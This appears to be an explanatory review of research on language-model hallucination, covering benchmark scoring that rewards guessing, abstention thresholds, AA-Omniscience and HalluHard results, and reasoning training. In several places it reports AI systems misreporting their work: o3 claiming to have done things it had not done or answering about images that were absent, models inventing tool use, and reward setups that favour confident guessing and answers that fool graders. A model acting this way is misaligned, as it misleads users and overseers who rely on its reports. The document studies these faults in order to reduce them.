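Kalai and Vempala's 2024 paper used a narrower framework without prompts or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a "fact" in that framework is anything the source documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 framework separates valid statements from errors directly, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of a false answer.

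Missing facts are only one cause of error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The information was in the question, but the model was bad at using it. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, as Lin and colleagues found with popular misconceptions.

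Hallucination is still avoidable once a developer goes beyond pretraining. A program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ because it would no longer imitate the training text, but a developer can accept that.

### Why any guess pays

Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

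*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever *p*, the chance of being right, is above zero. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive to guess is strongest on multiple-choice tests, where even blind guesses earn points. It is weaker for questions without listed options, where guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

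Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, mostly from popular leaderboards, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The nine included MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a model that says "I don't know" could still score lower than one that makes something up.

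The proof shows which behavior scores highest, but a benchmark affects a model only through what developers do with the results. In the post that accompanied the paper, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but argue that they motivate developers to build models that guess. The effect is more direct when developers also train on the benchmark's questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives the example of reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Any reply without the matching number earns nothing, so admitting ignorance gets the same reward as giving a wrong number.

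### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the prompt. For a chosen confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is now

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only if its confidence is above the threshold.

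With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, which is an arithmetic slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. If it is 70% sure, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining both have an expected score of 0.

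Exams for people have used similar rules, including India's JEE entrance exam and, in the past, the American SAT. Earlier research on hallucination also used penalties, but mostly without telling the model about them. Kalai and colleagues think the threshold should be explicit because otherwise no single model can be best. A model that often declines to answer would score best if the hidden penalty were harsh, while one that guesses more would score best if it were mild, and developers would argue about which penalty was fair. If the threshold were stated, one model could adapt to any threshold.

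They also want the rule added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if a dozen better-known tests still rewarded guessing. They quote Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community."

### Two models with almost the same accuracy

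The best illustration is in OpenAI's post, which compares o4-mini, a small reasoning model, with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a newer one, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions by Wei and colleagues. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstentions | 52% | 1% |
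| Guessing rate | 33% | 99% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | −4 | −51 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scored slightly higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. It attempted 51 more questions out of every 100 and got only two more right. If the two models have learned roughly the same facts, about one in 25 of the extra guesses was correct. A penalty of a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

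The comparison is strong evidence that a developer can remove most of the guessing with very little loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence that scoring causes the guessing, because the two models belong to different generations and may differ in many ways besides how readily they abstain. OpenAI made this improvement while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing, so progress doesn't require reforming them, though reform might make developers more willing to accept the two-point drop in accuracy.

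### Whether models follow a stated threshold

According to Moon's summary of the *Nature* experiment, four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a program that always abstains, so they still answered too often or chose the wrong questions to answer.

Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. This rose to 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. Without the line, some models made decisions on up to 40% of the questions that they could not have made if they had fixed beliefs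 and followed the rule consistently, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their own chances of being correct, so Moon also tested them with the probability supplied. For example, a prompt could state that a proposed answer had an 80% probability of being correct and ask whether to give it. The model should answer if the threshold is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.9. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

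These were small models whose developers had not trained them for this kind of scoring, so the results don't refute the claim that better incentives would produce better models over time. But they show that a sentence in the prompt isn't enough for such models, and that an increase in abstention doesn't prove that a model is comparing its confidence with the threshold.

### Costs and limits of the remedy

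Users may prefer confident answers, as the raters behind RLHF often do, and a new benchmark rule wouldn't change that preference. Kalai and colleagues can reply that the confidence threshold is adjustable. Someone who wants quiz ideas could set it to zero and ask for a best guess, while a pharmacist could set it very high. The researchers concede that the ideal penalty depends on the harm an error would do in each use, which a general benchmark can't reproduce. The objection still weakens the claim that benchmarks are the main source of the problem, because companies that compete for users have their own reason to make models answer.

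Penalties can also make a model abstain too much. A program that always abstains scores 0, which beats both OpenAI models in the table under either penalty. Moon's models got between 35% and 61% of the questions right when forced to answer, so at 91% abstention they must have declined many questions they could have answered correctly. Reporting correct answers alongside the penalized score would show this. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that developers can avoid this extreme. It reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

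The choice between answering and abstaining suits a question about a date much better than a request for a biography. Kalai and colleagues count a long reply as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they admit that considering the number of falsehoods would be more natural. By their definition, a biography with 40 independent claims has a 75% chance of containing no errors only if each claim is about 99.3% certain. A model that followed the rule literally would almost never write one. In practice, it could leave out doubtful claims or mark them as uncertain, but scoring replies only as right, wrong or "I don't know" gives no separate credit for that. Kalai and colleagues defend the scheme as an improvement on two categories, which seems fair for short questions and for tests such as SWE-bench, where a model could decline to submit a repair.

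The argument is least useful for explaining detection, because its proofs compare answers with a known truth and don't cover whether a reader would notice an error. Wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by a factor of 2.9 between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. Undetected errors would also have fallen unless the share of errors that readers miss nearly tripled, and the SimpleQA figures don't measure that share.

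Detection also matters for the incentive itself. Kalai and colleagues mention that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. If a grader accepts a share *m* of wrong answers as right, the expected score for answering becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*) × [*m* − (1 − *m*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)].

With *t* = 0.75 and a grader that misses one error in five, a model gains by answering at any confidence above about 69%, instead of 75%. Once *m*, the share of errors the grader misses, reaches *t*, the penalty no longer deters guessing, and every guess again raises the model's expected score. A scoring rule can therefore discourage only the errors that the grader can catch, and training under it could favor wrong answers that look right.

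### Whether benchmarks have changed

Some newer benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience, do penalize wrong answers. *I-CALM* (2026) describes abstention as a capability with its own metrics and benchmarks, but notes that leaderboards with right-or-wrong scoring still reward guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) modifies existing tests in its prompts for 11 frontier models, adding an "I don't know" option to GSM8K and to two multiple-choice sets, one on medicine and one on graduate-level science. One version deducts 100 points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above about 99% confidence.

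These are mostly the separate tests that Kalai and colleagues considered insufficient. As of September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* still lists four of the best-known benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) as giving no credit for abstaining. These four are old and don't cover the whole field, but they are the kind of established test the proposal was meant to change.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues don't regard this as a substitute for penalizing wrong answers. A model that invented every answer and gave each one 0% confidence would score perfectly on calibration, but a user who ignored the confidence figures would read only false answers.

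## Whether larger and newer models give fewer wrong answers

If models still guess because scoring rewards it, a test that deducts points for wrong answers should show which developers have reduced guessing. Jackson and colleagues introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of this kind, in November 2025. Artificial Analysis has kept adding new models to it, and the results now cover about a year.

The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. Each question has a short, exact answer that the researchers intended only experts to know. For example, one asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in Loveless v. Diehl, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case (Faulkner County). An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tried them on models from several developers to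 make sure the set was hard enough. As with SimpleQA, this selection makes wrong answers much more common than in everyday use.

The models have no web access. They are told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question that requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

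The benchmark's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore subtracts one point, so under Kalai and colleagues' scheme a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The prompt doesn't state that threshold, although Kalai and colleagues would have wanted it to. A model tuned to answer only when it is 90% sure would lose points for being too cautious.

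Because the benchmark's hallucination rate leaves out fully correct replies, it can be converted into a count:

wrong answers per 100 questions = (100 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate. Of the 61 questions in every 100 that it didn't get right, it answered 81% wrongly, or about 49. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate, or about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right answers and more than twice as many wrong answers as Haiku.

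Only three of the 36 models in the first round scored above zero, so a program that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Grok 4, from xAI, had the same accuracy as GPT-5 but a hallucination rate of 64%, which works out at ten fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-5.

### The first year of results

By late April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 57%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gave its hallucination rate as 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. That rate was slightly higher than GPT-5's, but because GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, it gave about 37 wrong answers per 100, a quarter fewer than GPT-5.

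The most recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised edition of the test. On 1 November 2026, two Google models had the lowest hallucination rates, Gemini 4 Argon with 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Carbon also had the highest net score.

In this table, the wrong-answer figures and every figure marked ≈ are calculated from the published numbers, so they may be off by about a point.

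| Model | Date | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16 | 22 | 26% | ≈ −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39 | 49 | 81% | ≈ −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36 | 31 | ≈ 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | 57 | 37 | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | Apr 2026 | ≈ 46 | 20 | 36% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Apr 2026 | ≈ 55 | 22 | 50% | 33 |
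| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Sep 2026 | 67 | 24 | ≈ 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Nov 2026, v1.1 | 68 | 22 | ≈ 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Nov 2026, v1.1 | ≈ 59 | 5 | 11% | 54 |

Google's models changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave about 40 wrong answers per 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview about 22 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 5, while accuracy rose only from 54% to about 59%. With Gemini 3 Pro's 88% hallucination rate, Carbon would have given about 36 wrong answers per 100, so nearly all of the improvement came from guessing less often rather than from higher accuracy.

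AA-Omniscience changed during the year, so small differences between scores from different dates mean little. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests, including this one, and reported that scores rose slightly because the grading had become more robust. Version 1.1, which followed in October, dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models scored lower as a result. This change can't explain Carbon's low number of wrong answers, since it should have made the test harder.

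The researchers publish a tenth of the original question set, so some models could also have gained an unfair advantage by training on those questions. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The scores differed by an average of 0.2 points and were almost perfectly correlated. Models trained on the published questions should have done noticeably better on them.

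Whether Carbon or Claude Fable 5.1 is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Out of 100 questions, Fable gets about nine more right than Carbon and about 17 more wrong. Carbon is therefore better when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, as is surely the case in medicine or law. Below that threshold, Fable is better. Argon may give both fewer wrong answers and fewer right answers than Carbon. It can't have given more than about 4 wrong answers per 100, but its net score wasn't among the three highest, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right.

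Fable still gives a false answer to roughly 70% of the questions it can't answer correctly. It gives fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, mainly because it answers far more questions correctly. A model can thus give fewer wrong answers by getting more questions right or by declining to answer more often, and Anthropic's and Google's best models have so far relied on different methods.

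The way models are scored may have contributed to Google's change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience v1.1 among the nine tests in its overall index of model intelligence, and an earlier edition of the index included the original version in April. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, a penalty for guessing in a ranking on which developers already compete. The timing fits their argument, but it doesn't show why Google tuned Gemini 4 as it did.

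### What parameter count predicts

The leading companies don't publish the number of parameters in these models, so the table can't isolate the effect of size from that of other changes. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a more direct comparison. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy in these models rose clearly with size, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall, and parameter count alone did not predict the net score well.

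Some small models did surprisingly well. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with nine billion parameters, had a higher net score than several models of similar or greater size. Newer models weren't always better. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, outscored Kimi K2 Thinking, a more recent model with greater general ability.

If hallucination rates are unrelated to model size, wrong answers should become less common, on average, as models grow. Suppose a small model and a large one both have a hallucination rate of 80%, but their accuracy is 20% and 50%. The small model gives 64 wrong answers per 100 questions and the large one gives 40. A larger model gives more wrong answers only if it is also much more likely to guess, as GPT-5 was compared with Haiku, and as the larger base models were in Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study.

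A model can also have a very low hallucination rate when it can answer few questions correctly. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the benchmark was 1%, which Jackson and colleagues recorded for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with a billion parameters. A model that small can't hold many expert facts, so it presumably declined almost every question. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

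### Conversations with citations

Tests of short answers from memory are narrow, because people often ask for explanations and then ask follow-up questions, and longer replies leave more room for error. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations of this kind, using 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One medical question requires the model to explain, with examples, how protein kinase inhibitors work against cancer, and one programming question requires it to name five libraries in the language Scala that perform a particular networking task.

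After each of the model's first two replies, another language model writes a natural follow-up question based on the conversation, so each conversation has three replies. Every prompt includes an instruction to put citations next to factual claims, so there is something definite to check.

Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions each for law, research and medicine, and sampled five claims from each reply, for up to 1,500 claims per field for each model. An automated checker searched for the cited source, read the full text where possible, and checked whether the source existed as cited and supported the claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if it failed either check. For programming, the checker examined whole replies, and a reply failed if it contained even one invented package or function.

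Under the rules, a citation with the wrong year failed even if the source was real, and so did a claim that its source only partly supported. The rate therefore measures unsupported claims, some of which may be true, so it isn't comparable with the rate of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience.

The table rounds the figures for each field to whole numbers.

| Unsupported claims or faulty replies (%) | Average | Law | Programming | Medicine | Research |
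|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 77 | 71 | 95 | 97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9 | 64 | 55 | 93 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 53 | 50 | 93 | 91 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8 | 34 | 32 | 74 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 38.2 | 36 | 16 | 49 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 67 | 63 | 96 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 52 | 37 | 86 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 45 | 26 | 86 | 84 |
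| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2 | 33 | 29 | 29 | 30 |

Within each family, the larger and more capable models failed less often on average. Across the three sizes of GPT-5 (nano, mini and standard), the average failure rate fell from 85.1% to 71.8%. Opus's rate was nearly 20 points lower than Haiku's. Gemini 3 Pro's was 61.9%, compared with 69.5% for the faster Gemini 3 Flash.

The benefit of size was uneven, though, with most of the improvement in law and programming. Fan and colleagues describe a consistent reduction in errors from nano to standard GPT-5 in every field, but in medicine the standard model did no better than mini. In research and medicine, even the largest models failed on most claims without web search, perhaps because the details of a guideline or paper rarely appear outside its full text.

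Newer models also did better. GPT-5.2 without reasoning averaged 58.8%, 13 points lower than GPT-5, and turning reasoning on lowered the average by another five points. All of these models date from August to December 2025, so they are an earlier generation than Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.1.

These results are better evidence that size helps than the comparisons between developers are, because models in one family probably share much of their training. They aren't conclusive, since a developer may tune its small and large models differently. AA-Omniscience also shows that a small model can give fewer wrong answers by declining more questions. HalluHard barely measures this, because it asks for long, cited replies and its checker skips statements of uncertainty. A model that leaves out doubtful claims will improve its rate, but one that answers very briefly gets no separate credit for making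 fewer false claims.

In law, research and medicine, the failure rate rose as the conversation continued, and some false references from the first reply reappeared in later ones. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 gave fewer false references in its first replies than GPT-5 (166 against 299) but repeated more of them (34 against 16). In programming, the failure rate fell over the conversation, which Fan and colleagues attribute to requests becoming narrower, for example from building a program to fixing one function.

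The researchers ran a separate test with 350 short questions to find out when models make up an answer and when they abstain. Some of the questions were about things that don't exist, such as a paper called "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials". Others were about real but obscure things, such as the identifier of a paper that had been cited six times. Models were more likely to abstain when the thing didn't exist than when it was real but obscure, in which case they were more likely to make up an answer.

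Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves some trace in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile but not enough to make it right. If so, more training data may turn some obscure facts into known ones while adding faint traces of facts that were previously absent. That would help explain why accuracy can rise steadily while models still guess readily, although the test didn't compare the same model before and after it had seen more data.

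### What web search removes

Web search lowered the average hallucination rate on HalluHard from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search in law, and Opus did slightly worse with it in programming.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues found that search cut the share of claims with a false reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. The share with unsupported content fell proportionally less, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus.

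Many claims failed both checks, which hides how different the two models were. Subtracting the false references from all failures leaves the claims with a real source that doesn't support them:

| Research questions, % of claims | All failures | False reference | Real reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 75.3 | 28.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 52.6 | 6.4 | 46.2 |
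| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.6 | 7.0 | 22.6 |

Almost all of GPT-5.2's gain from search came from getting rid of false references. Nearly half of its claims cited a real source that didn't support them, with or without search. For Opus, search halved the share of such claims.

Fan and colleagues offer two reasons for the remaining errors. Much research is available mainly as PDF files, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved, so a model could find the right paper but not read it. Claude also cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easier to read in full, which may be why Claude's claims matched their sources more often.

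These leftover errors are also the slowest to check. A search for the title exposes a made-up paper, but when the paper is real, the reader has to find the relevant passage and understand it well enough to see that the model has misdescribed it. In one of the researchers' examples, a model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but describes the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper required answers that wouldn't change over time.

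Two postgraduate students took about ten hours to check just over 120 claims from ten replies, and they agreed on 92.5% of the judgements about content. The automated checker matched their joint verdict on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content, so a gap of a few points between two models could easily be noise. The effect of search is too large to be noise, at least for Opus.

A hurried reader might check only whether each source exists. Of every 100 claims GPT-5.2 makes without search, this reader would miss 47 that are unsupported. With search the reader would miss 46, even though total failures fell from 75 to 53, because the miss rate would have risen from about 63% to 88%. With Opus, search would reduce the number missed from 45 to 23, so a lower failure rate would help even without careful checking. How people actually check is a separate question, but results for the two models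 show that a lower failure rate can leave such a reader with about as many missed errors or with far fewer.

### Developers' own figures

Companies also publish factuality results for their own models, and these often look much better. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models, without web access, had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers. On HalluHard, GPT-5 models without web search failed on well over half of their claims. Both results can be accurate, because LongFact covers subjects that many websites describe, whereas HalluHard uses specialist questions and applies stricter rules. OpenAI's figure is therefore a fair indication of how GPT-5 handles well-known topics, but not of how it handles obscure court rulings.

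Google's FACTS benchmark gives separate scores for answering from memory, using web search, keeping to a supplied document and describing images. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports the following accuracies for models from 2025. These results count as self-reported because Google designed the test and its own model came first.

| FACTS accuracy | From memory | With web search | From a supplied document | Images |
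|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |

Accuracy alone doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so a model that often declines to answer will score low. Gemini's overall score of 68.8% therefore doesn't show that even the best AI gets facts wrong about a third of the time, as Hacks/Hackers concludes. Abstentions may also partly explain Claude's score of 30.6% when answering from memory. On AA-Omniscience, which doesn't penalize abstaining, an earlier Claude Opus had the highest net score in the first round with only 36% accuracy.

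Search also narrowed the gaps between models. Gemini 3 Pro was 46 points ahead of Claude when answering from memory and 11 points ahead with search, so the memory scores are little help in choosing a model for work with web access.

Rankings of developers also go out of date quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest on Google's own test, guessed at most of the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer correctly, but about a year later Google's models had the two lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. A company's name therefore poorly predicts how often its next model will guess, and even the current model's results apply only to the setting and tools that the testers used.

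## Whether reasoning training makes models invent more

Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 made fewer unsupported claims with reasoning turned on than with it off. The first widely reported figures on reasoning models had suggested that reasoning made errors more common. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, gave wrong answers to questions about people twice as often as the older o1.

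### The o3 results

The figures come from the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report published with the models. OpenAI (2025) tested both models and o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, which asks about publicly available facts about people. The abstentions and guessing rates in the table are calculated from the other rows, assuming that OpenAI's hallucination rate is a share of all questions, as it is in its later SimpleQA figures.

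| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA: abstentions | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| PersonQA: guessing rate | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| SimpleQA: correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA: abstentions | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| SimpleQA: guessing rate | 83% | 100% | 99% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world. It was less sure about o3. It suggested that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, but said the cause needed more research.

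The PersonQA results fit that description. For every 100 questions, o3 attempted about 29 more than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI called the effect minor on SimpleQA, but o1 abstained on only 9% of those questions, so o3 could attempt only a few more than o1 did.

The comparison shows that one reasoning model guessed much more readily than another. It can't show the effect of reasoning training itself, because all three models are reasoning models.

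PersonQA is also hard for outsiders to interpret. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, said OpenAI had shared no further details of the test, as far as he could tell. He found the increase interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines about models hallucinating more than their predecessors.

### What later system cards reported

Four months later, OpenAI released GPT-5 in versions with and without extended reasoning. Its system card gives SimpleQA results for both versions, o3, and GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training. OpenAI also tested long answers without web access, using questions about people, places and other specific things (LongFact-Objects) and requests for biographies (FActScore). The last two columns show the share of claims in these answers that were false, from the system card's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing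 Disabled)*.

| | Reasoning model | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA wrong | False claims, LongFact-Objects | False claims, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 44% | 52% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| o3 | Yes | 54% | 46% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| gpt-5-main | No | 46% | 47% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 55% | 40% | 1.4% | 3.7% |

(o3's SimpleQA scores are about five points better here than in April, which is a warning against reading much into small differences.)

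On short questions, o3 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o, even though it almost never abstained. In long answers, its share of false claims was four to seven times GPT-4o's. Someone comparing the two models in mid-2025 could have concluded that reasoning training makes models invent either more or less, depending on the test.

The large gap in long answers had disappeared by the next generation. gpt-5-thinking had about the same error rate as gpt-5-main on LongFact-Objects and a much lower one on biographies. A *Nature* news report, quoted in Human Progress's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, noted that GPT-5 was still slightly worse than GPT-4o on LongFact without web access. But the difference is 0.3 percentage points, compared with almost seven for o3.

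OpenAI reported these figures for its own products and used o3 to list and check the claims. Even so, grader bias would have to be very large to explain a drop from 24.2% to 3.7%. Guessing on SimpleQA also fell sharply between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which are both reasoning models.

OpenAI also worked on a related fault in o3, which sometimes claimed to have done things it had not done, or answered questions about images that weren't there. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, it classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on such impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them, so the results show that this training can reduce the fault, at least on tasks that resemble those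 used in training.

More recently, the pattern OpenAI saw in o3 has returned in a milder form. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. In a hypothetical case, a response with 10 independent claims, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, has a 65% chance of containing an error. With 13 claims and an 8% chance of error for each, that figure is 66%, even though each claim is more likely to be correct.

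### Why the reward could have this effect

Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring applies especially directly to reinforcement learning, where the usual score of 1 for a matching final answer and 0 for anything else changes the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method that DeepSeek's researchers introduced, shows what follows. The training program samples several replies to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

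advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

It then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and the other seven replies have −0.38 each, so training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a made-up answer. If all eight replies fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore never encourages abstaining, even when it is the best the model can do.

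A habit of not giving up does no harm on a math problem that the model can solve with more effort. It becomes harmful if it carries over to questions that the model can't answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues that suggests it can. They gave models requests that needed a software tool when no tool was available, or when the only one available was irrelevant. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made models more likely to invent tool use, even if the training consisted only of school math problems without tools. Merely prompting a model to reason had the same effect, so training wasn't the only cause.

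A reward for the final answer also ignores the steps before it. If a model makes up a date halfway through its reasoning and still reaches the right answer, ordinary GRPO gives the sentence with the false date the same positive advantage as the rest of the reply. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that this lack of feedback on individual steps is a major reason why reasoning models hallucinate. They support the argument with three mathematical results:

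- When right answers are rare, training gets almost no signal and then an occasional large one. If *p* is the chance of a right answer, the variance of the update relative to the square of its average is (1 − *p*)/*p*. That is 1 when *p* is 50% and 99 when *p* is 1%, so learning is unstable on hard questions.
- To find rare right answers, the model has to keep trying varied replies, and many of those will be false.
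- A model that always gives the same wrong answer earns zero every time. Nothing in the reward pushes it towards a different answer, so it can remain confidently wrong.

I doubt that the second point works as a general explanation. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which basic reinforcement learning improved performance by making replies less varied. The third point explains why an existing error might survive training, but not why a model would make more errors afterwards. The missing reward for abstention is a simpler explanation for extra guessing, though OpenAI hasn't published enough about o3's training to show that it applies there.

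### Comparing models before and after

Li and Ng compared twelve models in six pairs, each with an ordinary instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They used TruthfulQA, a similar test called HalluQA, and HaluEval, in which a model has to choose the factually correct answer to a question from two options. The reasoning models had higher hallucination rates across the three benchmarks, an increase Li and Ng describe as dramatic.

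They then read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and found that most of R1's errors came from a wrong step in its reasoning. This helps explain R1's errors, but the sample leaves out questions that R1 answered correctly and V3 did not, so it can't show how often reasoning corrects an error.

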